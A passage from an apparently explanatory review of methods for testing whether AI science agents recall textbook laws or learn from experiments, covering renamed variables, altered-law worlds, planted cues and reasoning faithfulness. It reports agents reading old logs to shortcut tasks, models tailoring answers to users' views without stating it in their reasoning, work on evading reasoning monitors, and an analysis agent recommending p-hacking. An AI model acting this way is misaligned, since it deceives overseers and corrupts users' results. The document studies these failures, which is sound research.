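Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, looked for recall more directly. Over 100 rounds, they showed Qwen3-32B (an older open model) its best equation so far, along with its error, and asked for new candidates. The model exactly recovered 31 of 120 equations from the Feynman set, a standard collection of formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It also exactly recovered 17 of the 63 systems in ODEBench, a collection of differential equations from physics, biology and mathematics. When the team replaced the names in ODEBench with labels such as x₀ and x₁ and removed all domain terms from the prompt, exact recoveries fell from 17 to 2.

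The way the error fell also suggests recall. With names, it dropped to almost nothing within a few rounds, whereas a search guided by data would usually improve more gradually. Without names, it levelled off at about 10⁻⁴ of the variance in the data. But a model given the words "predator" and "prey" could also make sensible use of biology to guess the right kind of equation, then quickly fit the constants. Removing the names prevents both recall and this kind of inference, so the 15 lost systems are an upper estimate of how many the model had recited. The 31 Feynman equations have no anonymised counterpart, so it is even less clear how many of those were recalled.

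Other results on the anonymised systems show that the names aren't essential for finding the equations. In the discovery method LLM-ACES, the language model only suggests which mathematical operations to allow. PySR, a conventional program, then evolves equations to fit the data, and LLM-ACES requests new data where the candidate equations disagree. LLM-ACES found the right form for about 70% of the component equations in anonymised ODEBench, while a version of PySR that chose its own data without a language model reached 62%. These percentages aren't comparable with 2 out of 63, because both methods could request extra data and their scores ignore numerical constants. But the results make it unlikely that Qwen failed because the laws were impossible to find without names.

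The language model may still have helped a little under neutral labels. When Abhyankar and colleagues replaced it with a statistical rule for choosing operations, the method recovered 23 of 30 systems instead of 26. With one run per system, a difference of three is weak evidence that the model helped.

### Solving a familiar equation for a different variable

An experimenter can also leave the names alone and change the form of the law. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, did this with the Feynman equations to create a set of problems called LSR-Transform. They pick one of an equation's inputs, make it the output, and solve the equation for it. Take the formula for the mass of a moving body in special relativity, where m₀ is its mass at rest, v its speed and c the speed of light:

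m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

To make v the output, square both sides and rearrange:

1 − v²/c² = m₀²/m²

v = c√(1 − m₀²/m²)

The data values stay the same, but an input and the output swap roles. In a row with m₀ = 1, v = 0.6c and m = 1.25, m is now an input and v is the value to predict, so an agent that recites the famous formula will be wrong. The new formula correctly gives c√(1 − 0.64) = 0.6c. Shojaee and colleagues discard equations that their algebra software can't solve, and data points for which the new formula is undefined (here, any with m below m₀). They also keep the equations' length within the range of the originals, and have GPT-4o write a new problem description.

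Transforming the equations produced 111 problems. The best result came from LLM-SR, in which a language model writes candidate equations as short programs and improves them using the data. With GPT-4o-mini, it found 31.5% of the equations. Three models that saw the description but no data found between 2% and 7%. Transformed equations were harder than originals of similar length, even among the shortest.

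Some of this difference comes from how Shojaee and colleagues selected the problems. They excluded transformed equations that a language model could find without data, which guarantees a low score for models without data and removes some of the easier problems. The original Feynman set had no such filter. A model can also recall the original equation and rearrange it, which takes some algebra but doesn't require learning the law from the data.

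Later results on LSR-Transform are hard to compare because researchers have used different measures. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) again reports 31.5% correct equations for LLM-SR, and 42.3% for a physics-guided agent given three attempts at each problem. PySR reached 37.8%, ahead of both LLM-SR and a single attempt by the agent. PySR can't use descriptions or the meaning of variable names, so it serves as a baseline that works from the data alone. Access to the names and descriptions did not give LLM-SR an advantage over PySR on this set.

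*A-SR* (2026) and then *L2G-SR* (2026) each reported the best results yet with Llama-3.1-8B, but they measured whether an equation's predictions fell within 1% of the true values, which can happen even if the equation has the wrong form. Among the baselines in *L2G-SR*, direct prompting and LLM-SR both scored 34.2% on LSR-Transform. Direct prompting did much worse on problems with invented terms, scoring between 0% and 24% depending on the field. This contrast may not be due to recall, because when Shojaee and colleagues prompted the same model without data, it scored only 1.8% on LSR-Transform at a looser tolerance. The two set-ups must therefore differ in some important way.

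*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether equations matched and found single-digit accuracy for every method it tried on LLM-SRBench. *SR-Scientist* (2025) tested only on the benchmark's invented equations, to avoid memorised ones. The LSR-Transform scores given here all come from small or old models, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### When neutral labels are cues themselves

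A label that means nothing to the experimenter may still influence the agent. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) compares three kinds of label in a game where an agent must open every door in a sealed vault within a limited number of actions. Searching a door yields a random key and a shard. One particular pair of shards combines into a machine that produces the key for any door. The researchers gave the doors, keys, shards and machine new labels in every episode to stop the agent from relying on what it knows about such games. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, since replaced by newer versions, for 40 episodes with each kind of label, in identical vaults.

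| Kind of label | Example | Episodes solved | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | The agent invented rules and objects |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | The agent lost track of what it held |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | No invented rules or tracking errors |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the agent acted as if it were playing one. In one episode it made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then a sphere that resets the vault and a device to destroy a "rollback ward". In some runs it wrote its own victory messages. This behavior hardly shows in the final scores, since 24 and 26 successes out of 40 are effectively the same. The researchers found the problem by reading the traces. They describe a representative episode but did not count how many episodes contained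 invented rules.

The random strings had no such associations, but they were too hard for the agent to copy and remember. It misremembered its items and tried to use objects that weren't there. In a physics task, an experimenter who replaced "mass" with a string like 5GOSZE6r might see accuracy collapse and conclude that the agent had been relying on the word "mass", when it had only lost track of its variables. The vault experiment had no version with ordinary words, so it can't show whether single letters also made the agent perform worse.

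Single letters worked well for doors and shards, but they are riskier in physics. The abbreviations in Knežević and colleagues' study were mostly letters too, and they nearly doubled average accuracy. Variables labelled m, k and T, for example, still suggest a spring. Avoiding conventional symbols is safer, as is assigning the labels at random in each run, as Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues did, so that any remaining associations average out. The order of the variables needs shuffling too, or A may always be the quantity that comes first in the textbook formula.

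### What the drop measures

A physicist could fairly object that neutral labels handicap the agent. In the spring task, the names and units nearly determine the formula before any experiment. Mass is in kilograms, stiffness in kilograms per second squared and amplitude in metres. If the period depends only on these, amplitude can't appear because nothing else would cancel the metres, and the only combination that gives seconds is √(m/k). The formula must then be T = C√(m/k), and one measurement is enough to find that C is 2π. An agent that sees only q1, q2 and q3 has to vary each one to learn how the period depends on it, so running out of experiments doesn't mean that it reasons badly.

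Gemini used the same method on the charge-density problem in PhysGym. At level 2, it used the fact that ε₀E₀ already has the units of σ, so it only had to find an unknown function of a and r. This is a proper use of names, but the drop in score would not distinguish it from reciting the whole formula from memory.

The drop in the agent's success after the meaning is removed measures how much it depended on the information in the names and descriptions, whether it used that information well or badly. Any trouble handling the new labels adds to the drop. A placebo edit that swaps one meaningful name for another, such as "load" for "mass", can show how much renaming alone affects success.

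Running the named version without data helps separate recall from the other effects of names. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 problems with names and data, 30 with neutral labels and data, and 20 with names but no data. Removing the names therefore lowers the score by 50 problems. Ignoring random variation between runs, the agent can have known at most 20 of those answers in advance, so at least 30 required both the names and the data. If it had solved 60 problems with names but no data, recall could explain the whole drop.

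The experimenter can also restore the useful knowledge in neutral terms, as the reaction sheet does in the ion task. For the spring, the prompt could state how the units of q1, q2 and q3 are related without naming any of them. If the score recovers, the agent had been using the physical information in the names. If it doesn't, the agent may have been using the names to recognise the problem, or it may have failed to use the hint.

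The score under neutral labels is useful on its own because the agent can't have got those answers from the names. However, it may still have recognised a famous number. The speed of light, 299,792,458 metres per second, appears in the answer to the mirror problem whatever the variables are called. Neither this score nor the drop from the score with the original names can show whether an agent would give up a law that a name suggests once its measurements contradict it. To test that, the experimenter has to keep the names and change the law.

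## Changing the laws so that prior knowledge misleads

An altered-law world is a simulation that keeps familiar names but follows different rules from real science. For example, two electric charges might repel each other with a force that falls with the cube of the distance between them, instead of the square, as in Coulomb's law. This is a stronger test than using neutral names, which give an agent that relies on memory nothing to recall, so its failure looks like any other. In an altered-law world, relying on memory leads to a specific wrong answer. An agent that reports an inverse-square law has probably recited the textbook, which is very unlikely if it reports an inverse-cube law.

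### Which measurements expose the change

Suppose the simulator computes the force as F = 8q₁q₂/r³. The agent can set the two charges and the distance, and it knows that the law contains a constant but not its value. It first measures the force between two unit charges one unit apart, gets 8, and sets the constant in Coulomb's law to 8.

| q₁ | q₂ | Distance r | Force in the simulator | Force by Coulomb's law |
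| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The first three measurements fit Coulomb's law exactly, and so would a hundred more at the same distance. Only changing the distance exposes the difference. From the first and last rows, the agent can calculate the exponent n:

n = ln(F₁/F₂) / ln(r₂/r₁) = ln(8/0.125) / ln 4 = 3

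The agent also has to change one variable at a time. If it doubles q₁ and r together, the force falls from 8 to 2. An inverse-cube law with force proportional to q₁ fits that result, but so does an inverse-square law in which q₁ has no effect.

Noise makes the choice of distances matter more. If each reading has an independent error of 5%, the standard error of n is about 0.05√2 / ln(r₂/r₁). Moving the charges from 1 to 1.1 units apart gives a standard error of 0.74, which is too large to tell 2 from 3. Moving them from 1 to 4 gives 0.05. An agent that answers "inverse square" after measuring only between 1 and 1.1 has designed a poor experiment, while one that gives the same answer after seeing the force drop to 0.125 has ignored its data. The experimenter needs the list of measurements as well as the answer to distinguish these failures.

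### Falling back on the textbook

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind, built from 12 physical laws. It changes operators or exponents in each formula and adjusts the units of the constant so that the equation still balances. Each law has nine altered versions, which for Coulomb's law include the inverse cube. The agent gets each version in three separate tasks, first alone, then inside a simple apparatus and then inside a more complex one, for a total of 324 tasks. For example, in the simple apparatus for the speed of sound, the agent sees only how long an echo takes to return from a wall and must infer the speed from that. The agent has up to ten rounds, with at most 20 experiments in each.

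To check that memory did not help, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Nemotron Ultra to guess the laws without data. All three scored zero, even when the prompt warned that the laws differed from real ones. On LSR-Transform, the set of rearranged textbook equations, five newer models found between 29% and 35% of the equations without data, while older models found at most 7%. So rearranging a known equation protects less against recall as models get better at algebra.

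The score of zero may not hold for every model. GPT-4.1 guessed an inverse-cube law when told that gravity had changed. That was wrong for gravity, but the same guess for Coulomb's law would match one of the nine versions.

With experiments, the best two of 11 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 75.9% and 65.4% of the altered laws, while GPT-4.1, one of the weakest, found only 5.8%. All 11 models now have successors. The best two can't have recalled these laws, so they must have learned most of them from the experiments. Another language model judged whether each equation had the right form, ignoring the values of constants, and agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. Later scores may not be strictly comparable, since *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses a different judge, Gemini 4 Argon, on the same tasks.

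One of the failures shows an agent returning to the textbook against its own data. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find how the heat Q transferred to an object depends on its mass m, its specific heat c and the temperature change ΔT. The textbook law is Q = mcΔT, but in this world c had an exponent of 2.5. The agent divided the measured heat by mcΔT, which should have given a constant, and got 2.76 at c = 2 and about 1,015 at c = 100. The second figure nearly gives the answer away:

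ln(1,015) / ln(100) ≈ 1.50

The textbook formula already contains one power of c, so the full exponent is about 2.5. The agent instead tried whole-number variants such as c² and (ΔT)² in its Python interpreter, but none fitted. When it had used up its turns, it noted that the relationship wasn't simple, went back to "the most common heat transfer law" and submitted that.

In another run without the interpreter, the same model worked out the exponent of 2.5 from similar ratios. Two runs can't show that the interpreter caused the failure, although across the whole benchmark Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower with it (40.9%) than without it (50.6%). It is also unclear how often models fell back on the textbook law, because the accuracy score doesn't distinguish it from other wrong equations. Experimenters who want to measure reliance on memory should count textbook answers separately.

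### Misled, or given a harder problem?

An agent may also do worse in an altered world because the new law is harder to find. NewtonBench has this problem because Zheng and colleagues followed guidelines that call for making equations more complex. Some of the altered laws have exponents such as 2.6 or 3.8. All 324 tasks use altered laws, so there are no scores on the original laws for comparison.

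Their results suggest that difficulty accounts for much of the failure. GPT-4.1's score on the easiest altered laws, without any apparatus, rose from 17% to 52% when it had a Python interpreter, so arithmetic caused many of its failures. Without apparatus, GPT-5 found 90% of the easy laws and 88% of the hard ones, even though the hard ones had the most changes. With the complex apparatus, those figures fell to 73% and 40%. GPT-5 could usually set the textbook law aside, but had more trouble working out the altered law from what the apparatus displayed.

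Zheng and colleagues also prove that a finite number of experiments is enough to identify the law in each task, if the readings contain no noise and the agent can undo the known steps of the apparatus. The proof does not show that the 200 experiments allowed are enough, or that an agent could do the calculation in the time it has.

A better way to separate the two explanations is to test both laws under both kinds of name. The scores below are invented.

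| Problems solved out of 100 | Original law | Altered law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar names | 90 | 40 |
| Neutral names | 60 | 55 |

With familiar names, changing the law lowers the score by 50. That drop has three parts:

90 − 40 = (90 − 60) + (60 − 55) + (55 − 40) = 30 + 5 + 15

The 30 problems measure how much familiar names helped when the textbook was right. The next five measure the added difficulty of the new law. The last 15 measure how much familiar names hurt when the textbook was wrong, compared with neutral names on the same law and data. Without the row for neutral names, a reader might attribute all 50 to persistent recall of the textbook law, or all 50 to the difficulty of the new one.

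Even the figure of 15 is a net effect. In the inverse-cube world, the word "charge" still correctly suggests that the force depends on the product q₁q₂, which saves the agent some experiments. Familiar names could therefore help on some problems and mislead on others. If the two effects cancelled out, the harm would still show up in the number of textbook answers.

Another check is to run PySR, an equation-search program that works from the data alone, on both the original and the altered laws. If it does worse on the altered ones, they are harder to find from data, at least for that program. But Zheng and colleagues ran it only on altered laws without an apparatus. It was at least as accurate there as the models that don't reason at length before answering, and less accurate than every model that does.

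The test should also include some worlds with ordinary laws. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has one control scene with normal physics and 14 scenes that each change one law. An ordinary world provides a baseline and helps identify agents that assume every law has changed and would replace a correct inverse-square law with something else. For the same reason, the prompt should state that the laws *may* differ, not that they do. If the prompt didn't mention this possibility, an agent that measured an inverse-cube law could reasonably attribute the result to instrument error.

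### Secret worlds and old logs

Zheng and colleagues printed their altered laws in full, so future models may see them in training. ARIA, a British research funding agency, avoided this by keeping its worlds secret. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a multi-agent system with five roles. The Explorer makes some first measurements. The Theorist proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each. The Director chooses which to test, and the Technician runs the experiment without changing the plan. These three repeat their steps until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. When the record grows too long for the model to read at once, the Chronicler condenses the older part.

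Albert explored five virtual worlds, each with three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. The models took the same roles and had the same tools and time limit, so differences between their scores shouldn't come from the scaffold. ARIA published the results in June 2026 in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* The two newest models tested, both of which now have successors, had different strengths.

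| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 rules | 2 of 5 rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in any world | No more than 3 of 5 in any world |

No model found all the rules in ecology, genetics or physics. Rowstron and Chadha also report that overall scores rose markedly over about six months of model releases. An agent that could only recite real science should find few or none of these rules, so the results are evidence that the models learned something from experiments.

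However, the scoring is generous because each figure comes from the best of three runs. An agent that finds every rule in 30% of its runs would get full marks 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Albert's scores therefore measure what a model can achieve in three attempts, not how reliably it does so.

The score also doesn't penalize false rules, which is a more serious problem for an altered-law test. An agent that submits three correct rules and two false ones from the textbook scores the same as one that submits only the three correct ones. Partly correct rules get no credit, which could hide real progress. GPT and Gemini models counted the correct rules. They have agreed with each other so far, and people have checked many of the results.

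Because the worlds are secret, outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are or how hard they would be to find without misleading knowledge. Rowstron and Chadha themselves worry that games built with the help of language models may favour language models. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test with simulated particles that obey unusual force laws, keeps only some of its worlds secret. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), 11 of the 22 worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* are public so that researchers can inspect them, and 11 are private so that they stay out of training data.

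The answers were kept secret, but agents in early runs could see old logs and shared folders, and some tried to read about previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. Rowstron and Chadha don't call this cheating, because an old log is relevant evidence to an agent solving a problem. But reading old logs turned the task into looking up someone else's findings. The runs were no longer independent, because one model could benefit from what another had discovered.

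To prevent this, they isolated each run in a sandbox and restricted its memory. In a separate test, Albert had to design an alloy. There they wanted to study memory across runs, so they let agents pass on general strategies but filtered out exact parameter values. A later agent could learn, for instance, to repeat a promising measurement, but not which mixture had produced it.

### Bad data or a bad theory?

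Altering a known law still leaves the agent with a lot of guidance about which quantities matter and roughly what kind of formula to expect. *DiscoverPhysics* argues that existing interactive physics tests therefore leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. Two other benchmarks remove more of this guidance.

In *CausalGame*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, an agent designs drones and runs experiments to find the rules that decide which ones survive. Across its 14 scenarios, the game introduces noisy measurements, hidden factors and selection bias, for example by letting the agent observe only the survivors. If every drone hit in the motor crashes, the survivors will have no motor damage, and a careless agent will conclude that the motor needs no protection. All 29 models tested consistently failed to recover the underlying rules, and more thinking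 time did not help.

Unlike the inverse-cube world, where the data are sound and the agent's prior knowledge is misleading, the drone test uses misleading data, and remembering other cases of survivor bias helps the agent. A failure on the drone test is also harder to interpret, because the agent may have reasoned badly or its experiments may not have produced enough information. To tell which, the experimenter would have to give the same data to a solver that knows what to look for.

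In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) generated 80 systems, each with its own equations, from secret random seeds. The systems covered 20 settings, from ecology to spectroscopy. In 12 of those settings, they also discarded any system that matched one of 300 named laws. The agents therefore had no particular textbook law to recite or reject, and had to work out what each system consisted of, including any hidden quantities, such as a food supply that two populations compete for.

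An agent chooses experiments within a fixed budget and writes candidate equations, and a shared program estimates their coefficients. Ji and colleagues score the final equations only on experiments the agent never saw. These experiments start from conditions outside the ordinary range, involve new interventions or run several times longer than usual. A system without random behaviour counts as solved if the average prediction error is below a tenth of the system's variation for each of these types of experiment.

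Of the 64 systems without random behaviour, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31. Conventional methods together solved 14, though they couldn't choose their own experiments. Across all 80 systems, including the 16 with random behaviour, those two models solved 48 and 38, while the other seven models each solved between 17 and 24.

For each of the 490 failures, Ji and colleagues fitted the correct equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data the agent had collected. In 268 cases the fitted equations passed the hidden tests. In another 180 they passed only when the fit started from the true coefficients, and in the remaining 42 the data weren't good enough. So in most failures, the agent had collected adequate data but had not found the right equations.

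One failure shows why unseen experiments matter. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash revised its model of two competing populations and cut the error on its own data by 76%. Its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feeding rate, the revised equation for the second population b was

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The population shrinks when b is below 0.427/0.441 ≈ 0.97 and grows without limit when b is above it. In the low-feeding runs DeepSeek had bought, b never reached this threshold, so those data did not expose the fault. One hidden test, at a feeding rate where the threshold was 1.8, started with b at about 7.3, so the predicted population exploded.

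However, an agent can make good predictions from the wrong mechanism. On another ecological system, GPT-6 Astra passed the tests even though its equations were wrong about which population used up which resource. NewtonBench's comparison of formulas would probably have caught that error. Testing whether an agent understood the system therefore requires checking both its predictions and its equations.

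Unsatz also includes a small test of what happens when earlier knowledge no longer applies. Ji and colleagues built pairs of related systems that share one mechanism. Agents that started with correct equations for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without them. A control system was identical to the second except that it had a different mechanism in place of the shared one. Agents with the equations solved it in 2 of 42 attempts, and agents without them in 1 of 64. The old equations gave no clear benefit there, and we can't tell whether they did any harm, because agents almost never solved the control system even without them.

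### Learning the rules without instructions

Agents have made much faster progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments without instructions. The agent must act, observe what changes, and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score at the test's March release, 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

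Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models on equal terms. A harness is the part of the scaffold that passes observations to the model and sends its actions back. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point gap shows how much an agent's success in an unfamiliar world can depend on the scaffold around the same model. A low score in an altered-law test may likewise mean that the agent lost track of its observations, as Claude did with the random labels in the vault game, rather than that it relied on a textbook law.

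The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against the claim that language models can only reproduce rules they have already seen. Models may have practised on similar puzzles, but they still have to discover each new environment's rules by acting in it. So a general inability to learn unfamiliar rules can't explain the failures in CausalGame and Unsatz, at least for the newest models.

The result is weaker evidence about science because an agent in a puzzle can see when it has completed a level, and may complete it without being able to state the rule. A scientist who proposes a law gets no such signal and must choose experiments that could prove it wrong. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) contrasts ARC-AGI-3 with its own approach, which scores how well a scientific model forecasts experiments under held-out conditions. The puzzles also lack the familiar scientific names that make an altered law misleading.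 On Unsatz, where agents get no feedback on how well their equations work outside the data they have obtained, Astra failed on 32 of the 80 systems.

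## Planting irrelevant cues in prompts and tool outputs

An experimenter can also keep the names and laws unchanged and add a cue that carries no information about the answer. The agent can still run the same experiments and get the same results. If its choices change more than they do after a placebo edit, the cue is responsible.

In the ion task, for example, the experimenter could add the line "previous batch: lead assay" to the centrifuge log in a random half of the runs, without changing any readings. The agent might then report lead more often. Or it might still report silver but skip the hot-water test, or use up sample on an extra test for lead. The final answers would reveal only the first effect, so the experimenter also has to count the agent's actions and check whether its reasoning mentions the log line.

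### A tag that sets off needless searches

*Spurious Tool Use*, the source of the 39.2-point cue effect on school maths problems, measured an action of this kind. Yang and colleagues took 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 questions from DeepMath, a harder maths set where a Python interpreter helps. In each training run, they attached one cue to all the questions of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted each question eight times with both tools available and earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

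During training, the cue marked exactly the questions where searching helped. Yang and colleagues broke this link in the test by giving the trained model maths questions with and without the cue, including some from GSM8K, a set of school problems it had not trained on. They tried three cues that suggest searching: a made-up web-index reference, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, which is common in search-based systems.

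| Cue in training | Test set | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web index | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Reference | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Reference | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 57.4% | 48.8% |
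| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 93.4% | 81.6% |

The web-index tag raised the search rate on DeepMath by 19.9 points but barely changed accuracy. The model could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem, so a benchmark that scores only answers would not have detected the extra searches.

Accuracy was lower with the answer-format cue, but this cue is an instruction and could affect answers even if the model hadn't learned to associate it with searching. A model trained on the same questions without any cue lost 5.2 points on DeepMath when given this instruction, and nothing on GSM8K. The learned association may therefore explain much of the drop on GSM8K, but less of the drop on DeepMath.

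Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which cues that resemble program code accompanied the maths questions in training. The cues had almost no effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions from the same source as the training set. A notebook header lowered the rate by 0.3 points and a "code" tag raised it by 0.7. The opening line of a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but the same line also raised the rate by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

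One possible reason is that the model had learned to search but not to use Python well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual validation questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Another possible reason is that the code cues were weaker. To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. Code cues on the factual questions had only the weak effect on searches mentioned earlier, at most 3.5 points. Search cues on the maths questions raised Python use on factual questions by at most 2.2 points.

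Yang and colleagues conclude that a model picks up such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well, and that the effect is much larger when the cue's meaning suits the tool. The evidence for the second claim is fairly direct, because the training questions stayed the same and only the cues changed. The first claim rests on comparing two kinds of question that differ in many other ways, and the model didn't get better at maths in any run. Each result also comes from a single training run of one small model.

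How much the cue increased searching depended on how reliably it had predicted the need for a search in training. The answer-format cue raised searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points when every cued training question was factual, by about 12 points when 80% or 90% were, and not at all when 70% were. Each setting was run only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues then changed the reward so that needless calls had a cost:

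total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls)

A small model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary. With a reward based on these judgments, the search rate on maths questions fell to 0.3% or less with or without the cue, and accuracy held up. But the reported results cover only maths questions, which never need a search, so a model that had learned to avoid searching, even when a search was needed, would have produced the same figures.

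None of these questions is a scientific task. A needless web search does little harm, but a needless reagent test can use up the sample. The necessity reward would also be harder to apply in a laboratory, because judging whether an experiment was necessary takes more expertise than recognizing that an arithmetic problem didn't need a web search.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Hint experiments test how often a model's written reasoning mentions a cue that changed its behavior. In the best known, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2025), researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option, then examined the cases in which the model switched to that option. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though both models are now old.

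A trace that leaves out a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect, but models may not leave out every kind of influence equally often. A hint that names the answer requires no working, so a model can adopt it without writing anything about it. Emmons and colleagues studied more complex hints in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and found that an influence is much harder to keep out of the trace when the model has to reason in writing to use it.

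Later work also varied the cue's wording and position. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such experiments and adds a large new one. In one of the reviewed experiments, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) presented a cue either as an instruction to act on it secretly or as a casual aside. When the cue was an instruction, a monitor that read the reasoning detected between 60% and 94% of the changes in behaviour. When it was an aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how directly the cue is worded, because an instruction to conceal something also gives the monitor something obvious to look for.

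### The same preference in a message or a tool output

Gema and colleagues' own experiment varies where a cue appears. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the input also reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The same text revealing this appears in either the user's message or a tool output. It is either a short, explicit summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The experiment covers 100 scenarios about politics, ethics and other matters of outlook, with 5,000 inputs that contain a cue and 100 that don't.

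They tested 15 open-weight models, several of which now have successors. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, so that its opinion of one could not influence its opinion of the other. The analysis kept an input only if the answer took a stance and the same model had not committed itself on the version without a cue. From these judgments, Gema and colleagues calculated two rates:

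cue-following rate = P(answer follows the preference | cue present)

verbalised commitment rate = P(reasoning states the decision to follow it | answer follows it)

The second rate, the verbalised commitment rate, has a stricter criterion than the usual hint experiment. A trace counts only if it states an intention to tailor the answer, so mentioning the user's politics and then arguing for the matching side isn't enough. Multiplying the cue-following rate by one minus the verbalised commitment rate gives the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without stating that intention. If 50 of 100 cued answers follow the preference and 20 of those 50 state the intention, the cue-following rate is 50%, the verbalised commitment rate is 40%, and the unstated share is 30%.

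All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a tool output. Averaged over explicit and implicit cues, the difference ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The unstated share was higher for tool outputs on every model, by 3 to 21 points. Every model also stated the decision less often with implicit cues than with explicit ones, even when the comparison was limited to cue texts that the models had rated about equally clear.

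Pooled across models, the cue-following rate ranged from 58% for explicit cues in the user's message to 43% for implicit cues in tool outputs. These rates don't measure the cue's effect. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. Excluding cases in which the model had already committed to an answer without a cue reduces this problem, but a model's answer may still change between runs regardless of the cue. Some answers counted as following the preference may therefore match it by coincidence, in which case the model made no decision to follow it that its reasoning could state.

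Coincidental matches with the cue would lower verbalised commitment most in models that respond to it least. The OLMo models fit this pattern, since they rarely followed cues in tool outputs and rarely stated a decision to do so. GPT-OSS models are a clearer case of unstated influence because they often followed users' preferences but seldom said so. Comparing how often a model takes one side when the user favours that side and when the user opposes it would separate influence from coincidence.

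The two locations also differed in more than position, because Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call themselves and had the model continue from its result. The model therefore never chose to look at the emails. An agent that had chosen to look for the user's opinions might describe them differently.

Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the difference between the two cue locations in the share of influence that went unstated on seven models, and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because models more often left the influence of cues in the user's message unstated. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

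A separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then tried to detect from the transcripts which answers followed a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and produced no detectable gain for cues in tool outputs. An experimenter who plants a cue only in a scientific agent's prompt, and finds its influence acknowledged in the trace, has therefore learned little about cues in a log file.

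These preference tests are not scientific tasks either, and some tailoring is desirable. A model should give a novice a simpler explanation, but a user's preferences should not change the result of a data analysis.

### Telling a data analyst which result is hoped for

People who ask an agent to analyse data often want a particular answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions with users who wanted positive results, the agent recommended p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result), for example by removing readings from unfavourable days. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) coined the term PARKing, short for "prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes", for the related habit of rewording a prompt until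 the output fits the researcher's hypothesis. Measuring how much the user's hopes affect the output requires an experiment, because ordinary use has no matched version in which the user is indifferent.

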